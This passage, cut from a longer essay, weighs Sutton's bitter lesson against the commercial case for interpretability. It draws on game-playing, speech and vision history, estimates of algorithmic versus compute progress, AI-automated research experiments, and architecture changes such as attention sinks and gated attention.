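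That essay is only partly right to treat the episode as a counterexample to Sutton. The improvement came from replacing human judgement of positions with learned judgement, as Sutton would recommend, and search is one of his two general methods. Stockfish's developers also credit a collaboration with the team behind Leela, the larger system, for part of the later improvement in version 14.

The search still uses human knowledge, in the form of chess-specific rules for deciding what to skip. In August 2020 the evaluation did too. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki, reports that the developers gained about 20 points by keeping the old hand-made scoring for positions where one side had much more material. The episode is strongest as evidence against the strict reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, because a large learned system lost to a small one that used its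 hardware better. It also matters commercially, because the stronger program was cheaper to run.

### Go

Computers took longer to master Go than chess because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Sutton says researchers first put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and that this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale.

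DeepMind's AlphaGo, however, started from human knowledge. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions played on an online server, then improved a copy of it through self-play. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. The researchers suggest that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

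AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that after three days of training it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It used 4 specialised chips, while the older program used 48. The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of removing human data, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network.

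The same paper reports a better test, which trained a second network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The result reproduces, under controlled conditions, Sutton's pattern in which human knowledge helps early but is later surpassed. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human data and hand-made features.

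Human ideas about network design still mattered a great deal. When the researchers compared designs on the same training data, adding skip connections between layers raised AlphaGo's strength by over 600 Elo points, and merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. A 600-point lead means an expected score of about 97%. Neither idea depends on knowledge of Go, so neither contradicts Sutton, but a laboratory relying on computation alone would have missed both.

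### Speech and vision

In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Sutton recalls that some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. A program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced a given stretch of speech. The statistical methods won. In slides for a talk, Rogers quotes Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, as saying that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

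Deep learning later improved speech recognition dramatically while relying even less on human knowledge. Sutton gives no error rates for this change or the earlier one to hidden Markov models, so his account shows that performance improved but not by how much. It also shows that generality is relative, because hidden Markov models outperformed less general methods and were then outperformed by deep learning, which assumed less about speech.

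The margin is clearer in vision. Earlier programs recognised objects using hand-designed features such as SIFT, which picks out distinctive points in an image and describes the pattern of brightness around each. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet learned its own features from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for only 15.3% of test images. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) puts its lead over earlier models at more than ten percentage points, and attributes the result to the labelled data and better network designs as well as faster processors.

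AlexNet used convolution, which rests on the human assumption that a small pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The assumption suits photographs and Go boards. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's moves depend on where it stands and a queen can cross the whole board. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish at chess using convolution, so a built-in assumption can evidently be useful even when it is not quite true.

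Researchers still disagree about which assumptions the bitter lesson rules out. In early 2026 Vincent Sitzmann argued that three-dimensional scene representations are hand-crafted and that computer vision will outgrow them. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that three-dimensional shape is a measurable property of the world, so recording it is more like taking a medical scan than writing a grammar. It adds that some models trained on such data need fewer than a million examples, while image generators need billions of pictures. If specialists can't agree whether a method builds in knowledge or measures something, it is hard to use the lesson to decide in advance which research to pursue.

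### Whether language models follow the lesson

Large language models use enormous amounts of computation and very little linguistic theory, but they learn from text that people wrote. Rogers calls this a loophole, because Sutton warns about relying on the knowledge of a system's builders but ignores the knowledge in their data. A Go program can generate unlimited practice games, each with a definite result, whereas text that carries new facts has to come from somebody who knows them. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language technology more dependent on handcrafted knowledge. Developers now select training text for its effect on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

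Sutton partly agrees. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to perform much better and scale further. If they do, language models would be another instance of the bitter lesson, as the method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

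Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that in principle one can start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly, perhaps because people become locked into the first approach. The history of Go gives some support to both views. AlphaGo started from human games and improved through self-play, much as Patel proposes, and it beat a champion, but a later program that skipped the human games beat AlphaGo.

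The analogy with Go is closest for tasks where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a proof or a program, find out reliably whether it is correct, and learn from the result without anyone having written the solution. Sutton accepts that a system can have a real goal in mathematics, though he thinks the physical world is different. Rogers's argument is therefore weaker for mathematics and programming than for facts about a changing world, which somebody has to observe and record.

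If Rogers is right, the first premise of the numbered argument fits today's commercial models badly, because they depend on the human understanding in their training data. That would add little to the commercial case for interpretability, since a company can get more of this knowledge by buying better text. Rogers does call for efficient and faithful ways to trace a model's output to the texts it learned from, which some interpretability researchers might help develop.

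### Systematic tests of the lesson

Few researchers have tested the lesson on cases that Sutton didn't pick. Yousefi and Collins sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a major computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. They used three language models to score each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five principles, including learning over engineering, search over hand-made rules, and scalability with computation. The scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most steeply from 2015 to 2020, but the score for search did not rise similarly.

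Yousefi and Collins then examined whether papers that followed the lesson more closely attracted more citations. For each year they fitted

log(citations) = *a* + *b* × score

where the score is the total for all five principles. The slope *b* was close to zero in 2010 and 2011. It peaked at 0.182 in 2017, when each extra point went with about 20% more citations, and it was again indistinguishable from zero in 2021. Even in 2015, when the fit was best, the score accounted for only 17% of the variation.

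The study is good evidence that vision researchers moved towards general methods and that their colleagues often cited them for it. It does not measure how well the methods worked, and citations also depend on fashion. The language models' instructions listed neural networks as an example of learning over engineering, so the rising scores may reflect little more than the spread of neural networks. Yousefi and Collins also acknowledge that they had no expert ratings to check the scores against.

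*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, a reinforcement learning paper quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Bitter lesson*, found that general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than techniques specific to reinforcement learning. That supports Sutton's preference for generality. But people invented both sets of techniques, so the result doesn't help much in deciding whether a company should spend more on computation or on ideas.

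### Applying the record to interpretability

Sutton chose his cases after the results were in, from fields where general methods had won. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that these cases also share goals that are easy to measure, such as winning a game or matching a transcript. Nielsen offers counterexamples. Better algorithms, based on human understanding, have sped up the factoring of whole numbers far more than faster computers have. The physicist Kyle Cranmer reported that ordinary deep learning was almost hopeless in lattice field theory, a branch of particle physics, until researchers built in the symmetries of the problem.

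Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, suggested that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. A sceptic of interpretability could use this point, because we understand what happens inside a large language model less well than we understand particle physics, so designs based on that understanding may be more likely to lose to methods that rely on scale.

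The historical cases are less discouraging about how soon scale overtakes human knowledge. Nielsen complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built with AlphaZero's approach. Programs with hand-made evaluations much like Deep Blue's led computer chess for another two decades.

All four contests were between designs, so the closest parallel to interpretability is how Deep Blue's designers used lost games to create new features. Those features helped to beat Kasparov, but learned evaluation eventually made them obsolete. An interpretability team that patches a model's faults by hand might expect its patches to help at first and then become obsolete too, though this would not necessarily happen to findings that it uses to choose training data.

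DeepMind's researchers also studied what AlphaGo Zero had learned, by examining its moves rather than its activations. It had rediscovered standard corner sequences and eventually tended to play variations that were previously unknown. The analysis did not make the program stronger, but the new variations could interest Go players, much as findings from a biological model might interest a drug developer.

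These results are all ratings, error rates or citation counts, not revenue. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale raises average quality but leaves errors that users can't predict. Those users care whether the system will be right on their own task. Sutton's cases show that average performance rises with computation, but not how much a customer would pay to have the remaining errors found.

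## Measurements of how much progress came from compute and how much from ideas

The contests in games, speech and vision show which approach won, but not how much of the progress came from extra computation and how much from better methods. Researchers have tried to measure this for language models. If nearly all the progress came from computation, a company would have little reason to pay for ideas of any kind, including those from interpretability. If ideas contributed a lot, the commercial case for interpretability would still depend on whether people found them by understanding models or by trial and error.

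### The efficiency multiplier

Computation, or compute, is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Ideas have no natural unit, so researchers measure an idea by its efficiency multiplier *m*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Technical papers call this the compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying a company's actual compute by *m* gives its effective compute, the amount it would have needed to achieve the same performance without the idea.

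Nobody has a complete list of the past decade's improvements, so researchers usually estimate how much better models should have become through extra compute alone and credit the rest to ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of output that measured inputs can't explain. The remainder includes anything researchers didn't measure separately, so better training data usually counts as "algorithmic progress" even when no algorithm changed.

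### Epoch AI's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its number of weights *N* and its quantity of training data *D* increase:

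error = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" represents improving methods by letting each weight and each piece of data count for more, by a constant percentage each year. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

At that rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could have been added, and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scale and 5 to 40% to methods. The share for methods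 shrank over time and was only about 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

An investor who believes that "compute overrides cleverness" (Casado 2025, *Bitter Economics*) could cite these shares, but they don't measure what each factor cost. Compute could account for most of the progress and still be the worse investment if the ideas were much cheaper.

The estimate is also shaky. None of the models in the data directly shows a gain near 22,000-fold, and better methods tended to arrive together with larger models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho later reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found error bars that ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly bias the result, a criticism Ho calls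 potentially devastating. The true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they tested made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped.

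They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Undoing the main refinements to the transformer since 2017 barely changed how quickly it improved with compute. The multiplier for the switch to transformers is therefore a function of compute, *m*(*C*), while the multipliers for the later refinements are roughly constant.

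Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest compute budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

If the extrapolation is right, a company can record rapid "algorithmic progress" without having any new ideas. For example, a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each word, has a constant multiplier of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. Its multiplier relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, simply because companies keep training larger models.

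The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI describes the extrapolation, which covers a factor of about 100,000 in compute, as heroic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed ideas that suit large models because budgets were growing, and might have looked for ideas that suit small models if budgets had been flat.

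These results complicate the sceptic's use of Sutton's argument. Sutton expects the gains from built-in knowledge to fade with scale, but the gain from the most valuable idea of the period, the transformer, grew with scale. The transformer was a general design that made extra compute more useful, which is the kind of idea Sutton favours. The distribution of the gains also matters to a company deciding whether to fund research. Two ideas accounted for most of the gains over eleven years, so the value of a typical project is a poor guide to the value of the best one.

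### Data and model design

Most estimates combine the gains from newer training text with those from newer model recipes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han measured them separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it only about 15 times as efficient, much less than the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

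Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't show up in small experiments. Careful selection of training text may matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from poor data as well as good.

The annual rates implied by these studies differ for similar reasons.

| Source | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year |
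|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | about 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | small models, 2019–2025, new recipes and data together | about 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | best guess from the literature, including later stages of training | about 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) |

Even the lowest rate counts against the strictest reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs. At 1.6-fold a year, a company that kept its methods fixed would have to spend $1.6 billion to match what a competitor using methods one year newer could do with $1 billion.

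### Understanding or trial and error

None of these studies measures how much of the progress from ideas came from understanding and how much from trial and error. The history of particular ideas gives some indication, and the most quoted example is a component called SwiGLU.

A transformer alternates between attention and a feed-forward step. In the standard version of that step, the network multiplies the activation vector *x* by a matrix, sets any negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first half with a product of two vectors:

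output = (Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *W*₂

Here *W*, *V* and *W*₂ are matrices of weights, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero. One vector acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. The new version has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made the layer a third narrower to keep the total size and compute the same.

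SwiGLU reduced the model's error on unseen text from 1.677 to 1.636 and raised its average score on a set of language tests from 72.8 to 74.6. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of this and similar designs, attributing it to "divine benevolence".

Developers of open language models now use SwiGLU widely, but a mathematical account of why it works took six years to appear. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed a simplified two-layer network. The number of training steps it needs grows roughly in proportion to its condition number, which compares the patterns it learns fastest with those it learns slowest. Adding a gate reduces the condition number from order *n*/*d* to order *n*/*d*², where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the length of each input, so the network trains faster. In their experiments, gating had little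 effect on the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

Companies could profit from SwiGLU throughout those six years without having the explanation. But Shazeer had earlier work to guide him. Other researchers had proposed the gate in 2016, and he tested a handful of versions of it in a network that already worked well.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the transformer under identical conditions and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. SwiGLU, proposed by Shazeer, who also co-wrote the study, was among the exceptions. Many of the other successful changes were minor, made the model slower or larger, or came from the same codebase the team used for its tests. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its implementations,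 and all six who replied confirmed that the implementations were correct.

Newer ideas have done no better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 later modifications against a baseline that already included SwiGLU. At 1.2 billion weights, two modifications beat the baseline by a strict statistical standard and five did significantly worse. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, a small change to attention called Softpick, had raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point at the smaller size. Zhao and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for each modification, so some that failed might have succeeded with better settings.

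The failure rate shows that researchers are bad at predicting which changes will help, even when they have a published argument for each one. A sceptic can conclude that testing matters more than insight, but the high failure rate also makes better predictions valuable. If one test costs *c* and a fraction *p* of tests succeed, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. With tests at $1 million each and one success in 19, that is $19 million, so understanding that doubled the success rate would save $9.5 million per success.

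Chinchilla scaling came from measurement, not from luck or the study of models' internals. Researchers at OpenAI had measured how a model's error depends on its size and its data, and recommended putting most extra compute into size. Later researchers repeated the measurements more carefully and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues note that the first group went wrong partly because its models were too small. Understanding how models behave from the outside was clearly valuable here, but interpretability by definition goes beyond that.

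### When AI runs the trials

Trial and error used to be limited by the number of researchers who could propose changes, write the code and judge the results. AI systems can now do all three.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. They set eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on one H100 chip. Each contestant, human or AI, decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

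Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier applies to the compute used for experiments, not to the final training run. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

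Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions. Most solutions from both the experts and the stronger models combined known techniques. SwiGLU might well count as a combination too, since it put a known gate and a known function into a known network. AI systems may not need to invent new components to find the next improvement of that kind.

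If so, ideas become partly a product of scale. A company with more chips can have AI systems propose more changes, test them all and keep the few that work. This is search, one of Sutton's two general methods, applied to AI research. More reasoning between experiments also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, do this, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and the cost rose by 53%, though the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes zero. Such a search probably has the most room to find improvements in training data, where Patel and Han found the greater gains. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find just by testing.

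Automated search works best when it has a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Models also have weaker judgement where no score exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

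Scale is the harder obstacle. Each TasteVal experiment ran on one chip, but some ideas show their value or flaws only in very large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". AI researchers have to run expensive, large-scale experiments to find out which ones do.

The effect on interpretability depends on what each test costs. In the earlier example, an insight that doubled the success rate saved $9.5 million per success when each test cost $1 million. If AI cuts the price of a test to $100,000, the same insight saves only $950,000. Cheaper tests therefore reduce what a company should pay for understanding, at least for ideas it can test on small models. Understanding keeps more of its value where each test is expensive, especially if researchers can use it to predict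 which gains in small models will carry over to a large one.

### What an efficiency gain is worth

If a company discovers an idea with a multiplier of 1.1, a training run that would have cost $1 billion now costs about $909 million, a saving of about $91 million. The company could instead spend the full $1 billion and get a model that would otherwise have cost $1.1 billion, but that would not put it far ahead. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 10% increase takes about 25 days.

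The saving also gives the company an advantage only while rivals lack the idea. If the company spends $1 billion a year on training, spread evenly, and would use the idea for three years, it saves about $7.6 million a month.

| Rivals copy the idea after | Saving before they do |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $23 million |
| 6 months | $45 million |
| 12 months | $91 million |
| never | $273 million |

The shorter delays may be the realistic ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). That lag is in overall performance, and a single idea could spread faster or slower.

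Once rivals copy the idea, they also train more cheaply, and competition may force all the companies to pass the saving on to customers. In the worst case, the company that developed the idea keeps only what it saved before the copying. A $30 million research project would then lose about $7 million if rivals took three months to copy it and earn about $15 million if they took six. The same project would be an excellent investment for the industry as a whole.

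Some ideas are harder to copy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists proprietary data, methods that a company keeps secret, and improvements that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software. A rival with a small budget also gains less from copying a multiplier that grows with compute, although a rival with a similarly large budget gains just as much. A finding about the internals of one model could be well protected because rivals could not apply it directly to their own models. For the same reason, its owner might have to discover it again after training the next one.

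## Model improvements traced to the study of internals

Defenders of interpretability point to several improvements in neural networks that began with somebody looking inside an earlier one. Potts names a handful, from an image classifier of 2013 to recent changes in attention, and thinks the full list would be very long. Gao's denial that interpretability has made any major counterfactual contribution could still be right. Most engineers look at some internal quantity while they work, and it is easy to tell a story about insight once a design has succeeded. Four tests help to separate the strong cases from the weak ones:

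1. Researchers made the finding before the design, and the design used it.
2. Ordinary trial and error would not soon have produced the same change.
3. The change still helps in large models.
4. The finding came from examining what a trained network represents or computes, not just from its error rate or its equations.

We can't know what trial and error would have found, but it helps to know whether other teams reached the same design by a different route. The best evidence about large models comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and usually describe the design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they build their strongest models.

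### Looking inside an image classifier

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They projected the activity in each layer back onto the image to see what pattern had caused it. Many filters in the first layer responded to very coarse or very fine patterns, with few in between. The second layer contained distortions because the first layer's filters moved across the image in steps that were too long. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and the steps shorter, which produced a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier.

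The finding clearly came first, and it came from interpretability in the full sense. But any engineer might have varied the filter size and step length, so trial and error would probably have found better settings before long. The settings also didn't last, because later networks used even smaller filters, and many current image models are transformers, which cut a picture into patches. Zeiler also founded an image-recognition company, Clarifai, in 2013, so the work may have had some commercial value before the field moved to other designs.

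### Induction heads and cheaper attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its many attention heads scores the earlier tokens and fetches information from those with the highest scores. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic's researchers described pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. For example, a text may mention "Ada Lovelace" and later repeat "Ada". One head has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "preceded by Ada". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds that mark and makes "Lovelace" the likely next token.

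Anthropic's discovery of induction heads was useful to people who wanted to replace attention. A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, and it must cache data about all the earlier tokens. The alternatives compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The designers of H3, an architecture that drew on Anthropic's work, tested such models on small exercises based on what induction heads do, and the models failed. The designers then added one component that stores the last few tokens and another that compares tokens by multiplying signals.

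Similar exercises guided a successor, Hyena. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the post that started the 2024 LessWrong exchange, quotes Hyena's designers as crediting "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". A third design, Based, combined a fixed-size memory with exact attention over a short window. Its designers had traced much of the gap between attention-free models and transformers to poor recall of earlier tokens.

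In all three cases the finding came before the design. But the designers mostly borrowed a way of testing models, which was to have them copy sequences and recall paired items, and researchers had been training networks on such tasks for years before anyone described an induction head. None of the three designs became the standard for large language models, although Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, uses a descendant of Hyena. A participant in the 2024 exchange cited Hyena as a counterexample. Gao had not looked closely at it but expected papers on more efficient attention to be bad unless proven otherwise.

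Cheaper attention has since succeeded in large models, in a somewhat different form. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a 125-billion-weight model from Alibaba in which three of every four layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet. Each of these layers stores pairs of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*, in a matrix *S*. Before storing a new pair, the layer looks up what *S* already holds under that key and writes only the difference:

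*S*′ = *S* + *β* *k*(*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ

Here *β* controls the strength of the correction, and old contents also fade slightly at each step. In a comparison of models with 25 billion weights, the mixed design averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for full attention in every layer. It also needs less memory to run, because only a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the text. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a related method in 69 of its 93 layers.

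Interpretability deserves only a small share of the credit for this. The Qwen team traces the model's memory to earlier research on networks that store associations. The model's layers also use short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, much like H3's short memory. An automated search over transformer designs at Google found a similar use of short convolutions in 2021, before H3 existed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, describes the three-to-one mix as settled by experiment and reached independently by three teams. A seven-to-one mix lost too much recall. The exercises based on induction heads measure recall, so they may have been a more lasting contribution than the architectures.

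### Positional encodings

Attention scores depend on what the tokens are, and a model needs some other way to tell where they stand. Relative encodings, which replaced the absolute ones of early transformers such as GPT-2, use the distance between two tokens. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to that distance. Another, rotary encoding or RoPE, rotates each token's query vector *q* (what it is looking for) and key vector *k* (what it offers) by an angle proportional to its position. If *R*ᵢ is the rotation for position *i*, then

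(*R*ᵢ*q*) · (*R*ⱼ*k*) = *q* · (*R*ⱼ₋ᵢ*k*)

so the score depends on position only through the distance *j* − *i*.

Potts presents this change as the result of studying what transformers had learned, but the dates don't fit well. *L17 modern llms*, a set of university lecture slides, dates relative encodings to 2018 and the study *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* to 2020. The inventors of RoPE started from the requirement that scores should depend on distance and worked out a formula that met it, without needing to examine a trained network. Engineers also knew, without studying internals, that a model with a separate vector for each position has no vector for positions that weren't in its training data. The change was very valuable, but it is weak evidence for interpretability.

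Positional encoding has lasted well in large models, though it may not be permanent. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-weight model that applies RoPE to part of each vector, and Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* describes a model of nearly a trillion weights that learns an adjustment for relative position. Kimi K3 has no positional encoding, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it the first frontier-level model without one, as far as he knows. The Qwen team tried removing RoPE from its full-attention layers and saw little difference in early training. After later training, however, the team saw from the model's outputs that the version without RoPE was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping, so it kept RoPE.

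### Attention sinks and register tokens

A head turns its scores *z* into attention weights with a formula called softmax:

weight on token *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

An attention head's weights always add up to one, so its attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In most trained transformers it goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts how researchers came to name it in 2023. A team was trying to run models on endless text with less memory by keeping only recent tokens in the cache. The predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four of them restored performance, even though those tokens carried almost no meaning.

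In the same year, researchers found something similar in vision transformers. A few tokens from uninformative parts of an image, such as plain background, had unusually large activations. Probes showed that these tokens had lost information about their own patch of the image and held information about the whole image. The researchers added several blank tokens, called registers, to give the model somewhere else to keep that information. This removed the large activations, and some models became much better at locating objects.

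Registers are one of the best cases for interpretability. Probes, a standard interpretability tool, helped explain a fault, and the explanation led directly to a fix that took little extra compute and needed no assumptions about images. Researchers might eventually have found it by trial and error, since others had already added memory tokens to transformers for different reasons. Meta still uses registers in DINOv3, an image model released in 2025 with up to seven billion weights, which is large for an image model but far smaller than the leading language models.

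Language model developers have a more direct remedy, which is to let a head's attention weights add up to less than one. DeepSeek-V4 does this by adding one learned number *s* per head:

weight on token *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ) / (Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) + exp(*s*))

If three tokens each have a score of −5, the ordinary formula gives each a third of the attention, even if all three are irrelevant. If the formula also includes an extra score *s* of 0 that belongs to no token, the three together get only about 2%, and the attention head contributes almost nothing.

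OpenAI built learned sinks into gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) cites both the paper that named attention sinks and *Attention is off by one*, a 2023 web essay by Evan Miller. DeepSeek cites OpenAI and the same paper on sinks. These citations document a path from a finding about internals to large commercial models, which is rare. But Miller's proposal to add 1 to the softmax denominator follows from the formula, so a careful engineer could have found it without inspecting a trained network.

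### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team dealt with the problem by multiplying each head's output *Y* by a gate:

*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*)

Here *X* contains the activations at the current token, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate close to 0 turns the head off for that token.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 30 variants on models of up to 15 billion weights. In the 15-billion-weight model, the best gate reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding 400 million weights elsewhere in the model reduced perplexity only to 5.964. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%. Gated models also trained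 successfully at a learning rate at which ungated ones failed. When the researchers extended the models to handle texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a retrieval test and the ungated one scored 31.7.

The gate also nearly eliminated the sink, but that does not seem to be the main reason for the lower perplexity.

| Version of attention | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
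|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate that never closes below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gate values shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate gate values for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |

A gate that could not close left the attention sink almost unchanged but still produced nearly half of the gain. Sharing gate values between heads produced about 85% of the gain, while 30% of attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a separate effect of the gate, which adds a nonlinear step between two matrices in each head. Without that step, applying the two matrices is no more expressive than applying one.

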